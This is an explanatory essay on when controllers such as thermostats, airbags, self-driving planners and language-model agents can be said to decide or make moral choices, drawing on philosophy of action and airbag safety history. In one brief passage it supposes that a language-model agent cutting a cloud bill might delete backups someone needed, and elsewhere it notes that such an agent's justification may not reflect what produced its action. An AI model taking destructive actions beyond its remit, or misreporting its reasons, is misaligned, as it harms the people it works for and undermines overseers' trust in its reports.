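# When Does a Controller Start Making Moral Choices?

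## Controllers, and what it means to say that one decided

A controller is a device or program that reads inputs from its surroundings and sets outputs that change them. A household thermostat is a controller because it senses the temperature of a room and turns a furnace on or off. The software that drives an automated car is another. Both run without a person operating them, but people say that the thermostat "switches on" and that the car "decided" to swerve, to brake late, or not to brake at all. The wording matters because people generally expect whoever decided something to answer for it.

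Journalists often write that a controller "decided" something. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) used that verb for the way a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco handled its signal for a lane change, and described the company's cars as "getting impatient with pedestrians". Waymo's own crash reports to the US road-safety regulator are plainer. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces one about a collision in Los Angeles, in which the car "began to slow to yield" to an SUV coming at it on the wrong side of the road. Neither wording is good evidence of how the cars work, because journalists want colour in a feature and a company has reasons to avoid it when writing to its regulator.

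The contrast is also less clear than it first looks, since engineers say that very simple devices "decide". Controlguru's *Motivation and Terminology of Automatic Process Control*, a teaching page for process engineers, calls the on/off control of a furnace "a straightforward decision to make". Mueller, in *Airbags*, a guide from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, writes that newer airbags "use an algorithm to decide whether to deploy". The *Introduction* to a Cambridge textbook on control refers to "decision-making rules" in a clothes dryer. The everyday habit is therefore a tendency with many exceptions, so it is better to start with what these systems do.

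### How a feedback loop works

Heating a house shows the whole mechanism. The owner picks a temperature, the set point (SP). A sensor measures the actual temperature, which engineers call the process variable (PV). The thermostat takes the difference between them, the error:

e(t) = SP − PV

The controller then sends an output signal to the furnace's fuel valve. Suppose the set point is 20°C and the room is at 18.5°C. The error is +1.5°C, so the valve opens, the furnace burns and the room warms. Once the reading passes 20°C, the error turns negative and the valve closes. The room then loses heat through the walls or an open door until the error turns positive and the cycle starts again. The Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a US training handbook for nuclear facilities, calls the steps in this cycle measurement, comparison, computation and correction.

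It is a loop because each correction changes the next measurement. An open-loop system lacks this feedback. The handbook's example is a pump that feeds in chemicals at a speed an operator has chosen. If the chemistry changes, the pump keeps running at the same speed until the operator adjusts it. With a closed loop, the designer doesn't have to foresee every draught and cold night. IEEE's *Feedback control* explains that feedback acts on the gap between the desired and the observed value, so it can compensate for disturbances that nobody predicted. Even a thermostat can therefore cope with situations its maker never thought of, which matters when people cite the same ability in a far more elaborate system as a sign that it decides. The engineering concept doesn't separate simple controllers from elaborate ones. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, lists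 thermostats and aircraft flight control as examples of the same concept.

The rule that links input to output is the controller's policy. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) defines a policy roughly as a mapping from perceived states of the environment to actions. In symbols, a = π(s), where s is what the controller senses and a is what it does. A policy may also be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of each action in a given state. The mapping can be a lookup table or can involve a long search. In a Brown University lecture, *Modeling systems w/ feedback in simulink*, a thermostat's policy takes one line: if e > 0, the output is on; otherwise it is off.

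Policies also differ in how they are made. People write a hand-coded policy directly, including its thresholds. For a learned policy, they write a training process that sets the policy's parameters from data or reward.

Sutton and Barto call the thing that has the policy an "agent". In a footnote to the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they explain that engineers would call it a "controller", and that they chose "agent" because it is meaningful to a wider audience. The mathematics is the same under either name. Philosophers usually reserve "agent" for a system whose own goals and representations correctly explain its behaviour. Calling a controller an agent doesn't settle whether it meets that standard, which is open to argument.

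### Four controllers

Four controllers span most of the ground in dispute. The thermostat is the simplest.

Hyundai's *How does the Airbag System Operate?*, a page from an owner's manual, describes an airbag control module that monitors the system continually while the car is on and inflates the front bags if the car decelerates fast enough. According to Mueller, a front airbag typically deploys for an unbelted occupant in a crash equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 mph. For a belted occupant the threshold is about 16 mph, because the belt alone is likely to give enough protection below that speed. In its basic form, the controller's policy therefore has two inputs, crash severity and belt use, and two outputs. Unlike the thermostat, the controller doesn't maintain a steady value and can't correct itself, since the bag fires only once. Side airbags typically have to deploy within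 the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of a crash, which leaves no time for a human veto.

The motion planner of an automated vehicle is the software that picks a path and a speed. Other parts of the system classify the objects that the sensors detect and predict where they will go. The planner then compares many possible trajectories, several times a second, and passes one on to the steering, throttle and brakes. How many outputs it has depends on where one draws its boundary. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one boundary to another. The actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, or, at a much higher level, choices of where to go.

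A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to produce more. Someone gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, such as cutting a company's cloud-computing bill, and access to the company's accounts. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. This is still a loop, with the goal roughly in the place of the set point. But no line of code subtracts the actual state from the desired one, and the goal doesn't specify how to achieve it, so the agent might shut down idle servers or delete backups that somebody needed.

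That last kind of room is discretion, which is what the instructions leave open for the controller to settle. Discretion differs from degrees of freedom, the number of different outputs a controller can produce, though the two are easy to confuse. A factory arm that replays a fixed sequence of movements can take thousands of positions but has no discretion.

("Language-model agent" is the industry's name for these programs. It does not make them agents in the philosophers' sense.)

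### Three questions in one word

One night in March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Two months later, the news site The Information published a leaked account of the cause. *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Crash* (Meyer, 2018) relays its claim that the system detected Herzberg and her bicycle but "decided" that "it didn't need to react right away". *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (4brad) quotes more of the passage, which soon moves from the software's decision to how the software was tuned. It could ignore "false positives", such as a plastic bag floating over the road, and Uber's executives believed it had been tuned to ignore too much. The leak rested on anonymous sources. Documents that federal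 investigators released in 2019, described in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019), indicate that the design was also at fault because nobody had programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

The software decided, and it also did what its tuning made it do. Both accounts can be true, because asking whether software "decided" combines three questions that can have different answers.

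*Did the system select between options?* The car could brake or carry on, and its processing settled which. A thermostat likewise selects between opening a valve and closing it. Theories of action disagree about whether that is enough for a decision. Designers also often determine which options a system has. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that "can decide" to search, wait or go and recharge. The designers excluded recharging when the battery is high because they judged that it would always be foolish.

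A moral choice is a selection between options that differ in a morally important way. Braking or not braking for a pedestrian plainly qualifies. Heating an empty hall to 19 or 20 degrees does not, though the same selection by the same thermostat might qualify in a frail tenant's flat in January. A permissive reading requires nothing more, while a stricter one requires that whatever does the selecting also grasp the moral difference. On the stricter reading, the Uber case looks quite unlike a driver's choice to risk a life, because, if the leaked account is right, a setting meant for plastic bags screened out a person.

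*Is the system answerable for it?* This asks whether the system can properly be blamed, which means holding it at fault and not just saying that it caused the harm. Hew's *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) shows that a system can select an action without being answerable for it. Hew borrows a thin definition from computer science, on which anything that closes a loop from sensors to effectors without human intervention is an "intelligent agent". Thermostats, cruise controls and the valves in toilet tanks all qualify, as does a mousetrap, whose policy Hew writes out as a rule: monitor the pressure on the trigger, and if it exceeds a threshold, activate the trap. An airbag controller follows a rule of the same form. Yet a mousetrap deserves neither praise nor blame, and the people who designed, built and armed it hold all the responsibility. Hew reaches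 the same verdict about machines that learn, which is much more open to dispute.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects to saying that AI systems "decide" at all. Rehak argues that the word implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. This is a demanding definition, and it means that a system that cannot answer for an outcome cannot have selected it. Rehak worries that talk of machine agency draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy these systems. One can share that worry and still think that Uber's software selected between braking and not braking. Rehak also claims that such systems contain no internal representation, which seems doubtful for a car that tracks the objects around it.

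### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has almost as many meanings as "decided". Something is causally responsible for a harm if it helped cause it. This requires neither a mind nor fault, so the cause can be black ice, a worn brake pad, or an airbag that worked as intended but broke an occupant's wrist. Something is morally responsible only if others can fairly blame or praise it. Legal responsibility is a duty to compensate or a liability to punishment that the law imposes on someone. It often depends on fault, but under strict liability a person or company must pay for a harm even if no one was to blame.

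The Tempe crash shows why causal, moral and legal responsibility need to be considered separately. According to the leaked account, the software's failure to react was a cause of Herzberg's death. Moral responsibility might lie with the people who tuned the software, the managers who put the car on a public road, several of them, or someone else, and identifying the cause does not settle which. Silicon Republic (2018) noted that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family by the time the reported cause came out. A legal settlement ends a claim by agreement without establishing fault, much less that the car decided anything.

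A device that automates a task does much of the causal work, but responsibility can stay with a person. The Department of Energy warns plant staff that automatic controls do not relieve the operator of responsibility for maintaining the facility, and that the operator must be able to take manual control if a control system fails.

### Why complexity is not one scale

If a thermostat and a car both select outputs, selection alone can't explain why we say much more readily that the car "decided." One possible explanation is degrees of freedom, since the car can do many different things and the thermostat can do only two. Another is the learned policy, since training rather than a programmer may have set the numbers that determine what the car does. The last is opacity, which means that a given observer can't explain or predict a controller's outputs from its mechanism.

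These properties can vary independently, though people tend to fold them all into "complexity" and rank controllers on a single scale. A simple thermostat and a language-model agent sit at opposite ends on every property, which makes such a scale look plausible, but other devices don't fit it. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* illustrates the same control task with two products, the round Honeywell thermostat and the Nest Learning Thermostat. The Nest builds a heating schedule from its owner's adjustments, but it can only turn the heating on or off. The factory arm has a huge range of outputs, but it follows a script that a technician can read line by line.

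| Controller | Degrees of freedom | Policy | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain thermostat | Two outputs | Hand-coded | Low for almost anyone |
| Learning thermostat | Two outputs | Partly learned | Some, for the owner |
| Airbag controller | Very few | Hand-coded | High for the driver, low for its engineers |
| Scripted factory arm | Very many | Hand-coded | Low for its programmer |
| Motion planner | Very many | Often a mixture | High for passengers, variable for engineers |
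| Language-model agent | Very many | Learned, within hand-written software | High for almost anyone, its makers included |

Most drivers could not say why an airbag fired in one collision and not in another, but an engineer with the crash data and the source code probably could. Opacity therefore depends on the observer as well as the device, and it can disappear when the observer reads the manual. The other two markers, learning and range of outputs, do not depend on the observer, but they lead to different rankings. The Nest has a better claim to making decisions than the factory arm if the test is learning, and a worse one if the test is range of outputs.

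## When behaviour counts as an action or a decision

Whether the Nest or the factory arm has the better claim to make decisions depends partly on what a decision is. Philosophers have mostly approached that question through the wider notion of action. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* quote the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described the problem as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him". For example, a driver does something when she turns the wheel, but not when a spasm jerks her arm and turns it just as far. Decisions are a narrower class than actions, since people do many things, such as changing gear, without deciding to.

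### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, gave an influential answer in 1963. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, which may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and believes that this action is of that kind. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, stresses Davidson's further claim that this pair of attitudes causes the action. Davidson needs this claim because people can have a reason and not act on it. A woman who wants to exercise and also to avoid her neighbour may take the stairs. Either desire would justify her choice, but if only one of them caused it, only that one explains it.

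An event can be intentional under one description and not under another. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are descriptions of a single action, which his reasons explain as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler.

Whether a thermostat acts for reasons depends on what it takes to have a belief. We can say that it "wants" 20°C and "believes" that the room is at 18.5°C, and the set point and the reading together cause the valve to open. Davidson would have refused to describe it this way. A course handout, *Donald Davidson*, summarises his argument that a creature has beliefs only if it can recognise that a belief might be mistaken, and that it can learn this only by communicating with others. This standard excludes dogs as well as thermostats, so we learn little about machines in particular from their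 failure to meet it.

A motion planner has more of the required structure. Its predictions about other road users and its scores for each trajectory, on factors such as collision risk and delay, together cause the output, roughly as beliefs and desires would. Even if these count as the planner's reasons, the point about the prowler applies to the Uber crash. If the leaked account is right, the software did not strike Herzberg intentionally. It carried on because it treated what it had detected as safe to ignore, and nothing in it favoured hitting a pedestrian.

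Davidson also found a gap in his own theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. He knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out how beliefs and desires must cause a movement for it to be an intentional action. The same problem could arise in machines. Suppose a planner scores hard braking highest, and the burst of computation overheats a circuit board, which cuts the power and triggers the emergency brakes. The braking is not the planner's action, even though the car brakes because braking scored highest.

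### Guidance

Di Nucci argues that cases like the climber's all depend on a loss of control, and that philosophers should base their account of action on control instead of on prior mental states. The idea goes back to Frankfurt, who held in 1978 that a movement is an action if the person guides it as it happens. For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when something is ready to adjust its course to compensate for interference. The adjustments need not occur. Frankfurt describes a driver who is coasting downhill and never intervenes because he is content with the car's speed and direction. The driver still guides the car, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

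The adjustments must also have a separate explanation from the disturbance. A thermostat meets this condition, since an open door explains why the room is cold, but explaining why the furnace lights requires mentioning the thermostat. The airbag controller can't adjust anything once the bag has fired, so the bag's inflation is not purposive in this sense, although far more depends on it than on the thermostat. A motion planner easily qualifies, because if a gust pushes the car towards the kerb, the next plan steers it back a fraction of a second later.

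Behaviour can be purposive without being an action. Frankfurt distinguishes movements that the agent guides from those that some mechanism guides without the agent. Sweating keeps a runner's temperature steady by constant adjustment, but it isn't something the runner does. A thermostat is only a mechanism, so to decide whether it guides the furnace itself, we would first have to say what makes a mechanism an agent, which is the question in dispute for machines. Frankfurt's account is more helpful about the people who supervise machines. Someone behind the wheel of an automated car who is alert and able to take over in time guides the car even without moving, while a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi does not.

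Frankfurt thought that guidance extends to animals that have no reasons or intentions, and used spiders as an example. *Mind and Reality* presents this as an objection to Davidson, but also asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions. Defenders of the causal theory can also reply that the intention must keep guiding the movement after starting it. Di Nucci doesn't think this reply saves the theory, but it brings the theory much closer to Frankfurt's account.

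### Settling an open question

Deciding usually involves more than acting. On a common view, to decide is to form an intention when the question of what to do was open beforehand. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a desire with a matching belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely think that an intention is something further, with its own role in long-term planning and in starting and guiding action. Davidson later pointed out that someone can intend to do something, such as build a squirrel house, without having deliberated or decided about it.

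A plain thermostat has no open question to settle, because one subtraction fixes its output once the reading is in. A car's planner is a harder case. Before it ranks its many candidate trajectories, it faces something like an open question, but only in the sense that the computation hasn't finished, since the inputs typically determine the ranking as surely as they determine the thermostat's output. Whether that disqualifies the planner depends on one's view of human deliberation. Someone who believes that brains are also deterministic would have to apply the same objection to people.

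The case for saying that the planner has an intention is weaker. A driver who has decided to take the next exit stops deliberating and starts looking for the right lane. A planner that computes a new trajectory from scratch several times a second keeps each plan for only a fraction of a second. Engineers could make it more like the driver by adding a penalty for departing from the previous plan, so that it kept to a lane change unless conditions changed enough. A language-model agent that writes a list of steps and works through it comes closer still to having an intention, since the list can constrain what it does an hour later.

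### One mechanism or many

To apply Frankfurt's account, we need a way to tell an agent from a mechanism. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. A thermostat at least illustrates this pattern. It "wants" a warmer room, "thinks" closing the switch will produce one, and closes the switch.

The philosopher Ned Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime. If a customer puts in a nickel, the machine goes into a different state, in which one more nickel will buy the Coke. Block called this state a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that in that state the machine does nothing that it "thinks" will get it a nickel.

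But Bennett goes on to reject the thermostat as well. Suppose that it keeps a room close to 68°F. Its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and this one generalisation covers everything that the goal was supposed to explain. When a single mechanism accounts for all the behaviour, Bennett argues, the description in terms of goals is false, even if it is stimulating. (Daniel Dennett, who recommends taking an "intentional stance" towards anything whose behaviour it helps to predict, is more indulgent.)

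Bennett calls his alternative the unity condition. A goal explains behaviour only if it unites instances of behaviour that no single mechanism would unite. An animal that runs, digs, swims or keeps still to get food, prompted by many different sights and smells, meets this condition. Someone who knows what the animal is after can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, which would be very hard to predict from its physiology. If one simple link between the position of the fly and the movement of the tongue turned out to explain every catch a chameleon makes, most people would stop saying that the chameleon has a goal. A single mechanism rules out a goal even if nobody knows the mechanism is there, so a thermostat in a sealed box has no more of a goal than one with its cover off.

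A motion planner probably meets Bennett's condition, even though it could be called a single mechanism because it always picks the trajectory with the best score. In Bennett's narrower sense, behaviour has a single mechanism if the inputs are all of one sensory kind and the outputs all of one kind of movement, give or take a few settings. A planner may avoid a cyclist by braking, steering round or waiting, and the prompt may be a laser reflection or the brake lights of the van ahead. Each of these prompts is evidence of a possible collision, and that shared feature is the sort of unity Bennett asks for.

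Christian List and Philip Pettit set a less demanding standard in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether organisations can be agents. Dai quotes their three conditions in *Beyond Personhood* (2024). An agent has states that represent how things are, and it has motivational states that specify how it requires things to be. It can also process the two together, so that it intervenes when the world doesn't match the specification. List and Pettit's example is a small robot on a table that stays still while the cylinders around it are upright. When one falls over, the robot rolls across and stands it up again. Dai applies these conditions to a language model, counting its weights and activations as representations, and the user's prompt and any fine-tuning as motivation.

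If the robot meets these conditions, the thermostat seems to meet them too. Its sensor reading represents the room's temperature, its set point specifies how warm the room should be, and its valve opens when the two differ. List and Pettit can set such broad conditions for agency because they don't think agency alone makes something fit to be held responsible. For that, an agent must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. A thermostat in a frail tenant's flat may well face such a choice, but it can't judge the options.

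### Rewiring the thermostat

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by experiment instead of by looking for inner states. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

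Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. By going right, the mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

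and by going left with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenters switch the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and let the mouse find this out over repeated trials. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left.

The change in policy must also depend on the action's effects. Experimenters can check this by cutting the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so that the choice makes no difference. If the mouse's policy then stops responding to where the cheese is, the choice counts as a decision and getting the cheese counts as the mouse's objective. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and objectives under certain assumptions. One is that every agent picks the best policy after every change, which few real systems do.

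In the case of the thermostat, let k be the effect that the appliance has on the room's temperature when it is on. For a heater k is positive, and for a cooler it is negative. The thermostat's policy is to switch on when e > 0, which works well with a heater. Now someone rewires the heater so that it cools. At 18.5°C the error is still +1.5°C, so the thermostat switches the appliance on. The room falls to 17°C, the error grows to +3°C, and the appliance stays on and makes the room colder still. What the room needs is the opposite rule, on when e < 0. A rule that works for both appliances is:

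on if k × e > 0, otherwise off

The thermostat's rule does not include k, so the device behaves as before and is not an agent by this test. Its designers would probably have written a different rule had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. A learner still in training resembles the designers. If its reward depends on how close the room stays to 20°C, switching on in a cold room now brings less reward, so training pushes its policy towards the opposite behaviour.

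When training stops and the policy is frozen, this ability usually disappears. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the learned policy, in general, is not. A frozen policy that took months to train is in the same position as a thermostat. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The philosopher Fred Dretske had earlier given learning a similar role in explaining behaviour.

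But an agent's behaviour can change while its parameters stay fixed. For example, if someone tells a language-model agent that the command for stopping a server now starts one, the agent may well stop using that command. Kenton and colleagues mention natural language as an easy way to tell people about such changes, and it works for these agents too. One could say that the agent has changed its policy, or that it has applied the same policy to a new input. Kenton and colleagues accept some relativity here, because under their method, whether something counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the model.

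Bennett would also disagree with them about frozen policies. He imagines animals that cannot learn but have a large stock of hard-wired ways to get food, each suited to different clues. They would cope well until their surroundings changed, and a few such changes would kill them. Bennett thinks goals could still explain what they do. Evolution would have kept these mechanisms because they get food, so an observer could predict ways of getting food that nobody had yet seen the animals use. He says the same of creatures whose designer built in the mechanisms for that purpose. A trained planner that no longer learns is much like one of these animals.

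*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a formal definition that also ignores how a system came about and doesn't exclude frozen policies. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world. The paper proposes checking whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about such a problem, and its behaviour as a solution.

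The test in *Discovering Agents* is a good way to find out what a system, or whoever made it, is trying to achieve. It is weaker evidence about whether a frozen planner decides anything, because the planner compares trajectories and picks one whatever the test's result. The planner lacks a way to adapt when its choices stop serving their purpose.

### Degrees and thresholds

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the definition from *Discovering Agents* but describes agency as a spectrum. It grades systems on how they generate actions, how well they model the outcomes, and how they adapt. A thermostat reacts to the current temperature, has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt. An autonomous car keeps an estimate of its own state and surroundings, models what steering and braking will do, and adjusts to conditions. Some robotic grippers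 go further than the car in how they adapt, because they update their own parameters after a failed grasp. Humans rank highest because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently and can change how they learn.

Yet Miehling and colleagues also say that their definition excludes thermostats, so they accept a threshold as well as a spectrum. Bennett does too. In his view, a single mechanism rules goals out, thousands of mechanisms make talk of goals entirely proper, and cases in between are "so-so". This is consistent, because a property can be absent from some systems and present to different degrees in others.

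The ranking of systems depends on the criterion, though. Miehling and colleagues grade language models below cars on modelling outcomes, because they credit the models only with correlations between prompts and responses, but they grade the two equally on adaptation. The low grade on modelling outcomes looks doubtful for a language-model agent that runs a command, reads the result and then tries something else.

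The threshold is also easier to cross than the exclusion of thermostats suggests. Suppose an engineer adds a line to the thermostat's program that reverses the switching rule if the appliance has been on for ten minutes and the room has moved further from the set point. If someone then rewires the heater to cool, the thermostat adapts after ten minutes. It still has only two outputs and a hand-coded policy that fits on an index card. But the new line does harm if the owner replaces the heater with underfloor pipes that take an hour to warm the room. After ten minutes the room is still getting colder, so the thermostat reverses its rule and turns off the heat.

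The improved thermostat can cope with one change in what its actions do but not with another. A controller either can or can't handle a particular change, but the range of changes it can handle is a matter of degree. That range may not match how sophisticated the controller looks in normal use. For example, a planner might compare hundreds of trajectories, but if its model treats the brakes as new, it will keep choosing stopping distances that the car can't manage once the brakes wear.

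## Moral choices made at the design stage and in operation

An airbag controller fails most philosophical tests for agency because it applies one rule, fires once and can't correct itself. But American airbags of the early 1990s protected some people in a way that put others at risk, and someone had to choose that design.

### How forcefully an airbag should inflate

In 1984, the US government ordered carmakers to fit automatic protection such as airbags, particularly to protect people who weren't wearing seat belts. Only 12.5% of car occupants wore belts that year, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a proposal that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued at the end of 1996.

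Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, explains how that aim affected the force of the bag. Cars had to pass two crash tests into a rigid barrier at 30 mph, one of them with unbelted dummies. A bag has less than 50 milliseconds to fill, and stopping a large, unbelted person takes a lot of gas. The pressure is much higher at the start than when the bag is full, so the first two or three inches of the bag's path were dangerous to anyone in them.

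The test dummies all represented a man of average size. A man that size who sits normally meets the airbag after its initial burst. A baby in a rear-facing seat is close to the dashboard the whole time, and an unbelted child slides towards it when the driver brakes before a crash. Short drivers sit closer to the airbag because they pull the seat forward to reach the pedals. NHTSA estimated that by November 1996 airbags had saved 1,664 people and killed 52 in fairly minor crashes. The dead included 32 children, nine of them infants in rear-facing seats, and 19 drivers, ten of them women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches. The early airbags raised the overall risk of death for children aged 12 and under.

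The airbags that caused these deaths were working as designed. Manufacturers had raised the possibility of such deaths at a public meeting in 1969. In 1984, the agency's analysts wrote that a small number of children might be at greater risk from the airbag than from the crash, and compared airbags to a life-saving drug with side effects.

The controller's part in this was narrow. It sensed how severe the crash was, but not who was in the seat. Trading a child's safety against a large man's was not one of its options, because the design of the bag and its inflator had fixed the force before the car left the factory. Even on the permissive reading of "moral choice", which doesn't require the selector to understand anything, the controller carried this choice without making it. (On that reading it did make another one, between firing and not firing, whenever there was a baby in front of it.)

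In its 1996 proposal, NHTSA reconsidered how forceful airbags should be and examined two changes to the tests that would let carmakers use weaker bags. If every car had airbags, it estimated, the milder change would save 39 children a year but lead to the deaths of 86 to 280 unbelted teenage and adult passengers whom the existing bags would have saved. The stronger change would save up to 83 children but lead to 115 to 336 such deaths. The agency was willing to accept this trade-off even if more people died overall. It argued that a safety device should not kill significant numbers of people in crashes they would otherwise have survived. It also held that "greater weight must be placed on protecting young children", who depend on other people's judgement, whereas an adult can buckle up.

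There was little sign of the feared harm. Carmakers redesigned most bags for the 1998 and 1999 models. Kahane compared fatal crashes before and after the rule change and found that the risk of death in frontal crashes fell by 45% for children in the front seat and did not change significantly for adults and teenagers. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 deaths from airbags up to January 2009, 191 of them children's, and an estimated 28,244 lives saved. About 60% of the people saved were unbelted, so the designers of the forceful early bags were right about whom airbags would help.

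In newer airbags, the controller makes some of the choice during operation. NHTSA's proposal for them, *Motor vehicle safety standards*, added dummies of small women and of children aged one, three and six to the tests. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* describes how such a system can sense an occupant's weight or position and keep the bag from inflating. The controller now selects whether to treat an occupant as an adult or a child, but its designers still choose the weight below which the bag stays off.

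### Four kinds of ethical machine

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, intended or not. This is a very loose use of "agent", since it includes a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Designers build ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, into an implicit ethical agent. Moor's examples are a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground and a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about things.

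The thermostat in a frail tenant's flat is an ethical impact agent. If its maker protects such tenants by preventing anyone from setting it below 16°C, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. The airbag controller is clearly an implicit ethical agent too. Moor divides these agents into machines with built-in virtue and machines with built-in vice, such as a hijacked computer that sends spam. Early airbags don't fit neatly into either group, because the same design protected a father at the wheel and endangered the baby beside him.

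Of the four, a language-model agent has the best claim to be an explicit ethical agent. Moor thinks the most convincing way to assess a machine's ethical competence is to ask it to justify its decisions, and only the language-model agent can reply. If it leaves some backups alone and explains that a colleague may need them, it has at least identified a morally relevant fact that nobody listed for it. But a good justification is weaker evidence than Moor suggests. Davidson's point that a person can have one reason for an action and act on a different one applies here too, so the agent's explanation may not describe what produced the command.

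The motion planner is near the border between implicit and explicit ethical agency, a distinction that Moor says may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that a machine that is given values for possible outcomes and calculates which action maximises the total does not reason about ethics any more than a calculator does. They would therefore class a planner that only does this as implicit.

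However, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also think that Moor relies too much on the inner workings of machines, and they propose a test that an outside observer can apply. A machine is explicitly ethical if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory, and if nobody can guarantee that the machine will always comply with that theory. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner that generally avoids pushing toddlers downstairs, although its maker can't promise that it never will. A planner in ordinary traffic might well pass this test, even if it only adds up numbers internally. Oddly, a machine would stop being explicitly ethical under this test if its engineers made it perfectly dependable. The comparison with a calculator is more persuasive, but it mainly shows that the planner did not choose its numbers.

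### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

*LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a simpler machine whose moral content is easy to inspect. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up whatever fits, including beetles and spiders. Bendel designed one that would spare ladybirds and similar insects, and planned for students to build a prototype. A colour sensor would look for red or yellow, and software would check for the pattern of spots. Because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, image recognition would then examine the whole object.

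The robot follows a decision tree, which starts from the activity of vacuuming:

1. Is anything in the robot's path? If not, it carries on.
2. If so, is it an animal? If not, the robot considers other factors.
3. If it is an animal, how big is it? A cat is too large for the suction to harm. A ladybird is not, so the robot has to stop. It may also alert the owner or try to scare the insect away.

Bendel adds numbered notes to the branches, giving moral reasons for them as well as reasons of cost and safe operation. The notes help developers justify each branch, and the maker can print them in the manual. Bendel thinks that making such considerations explicit produces, "in a certain sense", a moral machine. But the notes are for the people who build and buy the robot, which would follow the same branches and spare the same insects without them.

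Bendel also mentions that a robot able to recognise what it is about to suck up could save dropped jewellery. A decision tree for earrings could look much like the one for ladybirds, but check for metal instead of an animal. The robot would stop in both cases, and its processing would not distinguish stopping for ethical reasons from stopping to protect property. LADYBIRD doesn't understand that difference, so on the stricter reading it doesn't make a moral choice.

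It does settle something that Bendel could not, which is whether the red speck by the sofa tonight is an insect.

### Two paths and one weight

A planner also applies general instructions to particular scenes, but it may have to trade one person's safety against another's. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a van has stopped in the road and an automated car can pass it in two ways. The planner estimates the pedestrian's and the passenger's probability of injury on each path.

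| | Pedestrian | Passenger | Total, equal weights | Total, passenger counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Path B | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

The planner takes the path with the lower total. With equal weights, that is B. If harm to the passenger counts double, it is A, and the pedestrian's risk is two and a half times what it would have been. More generally, if w is the weight on harm to the passenger, the totals are:

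A: 0.010 + 0.002w

B: 0.004 + 0.006w

They are equal when w = 1.5. Below that the car takes B, and above it A.

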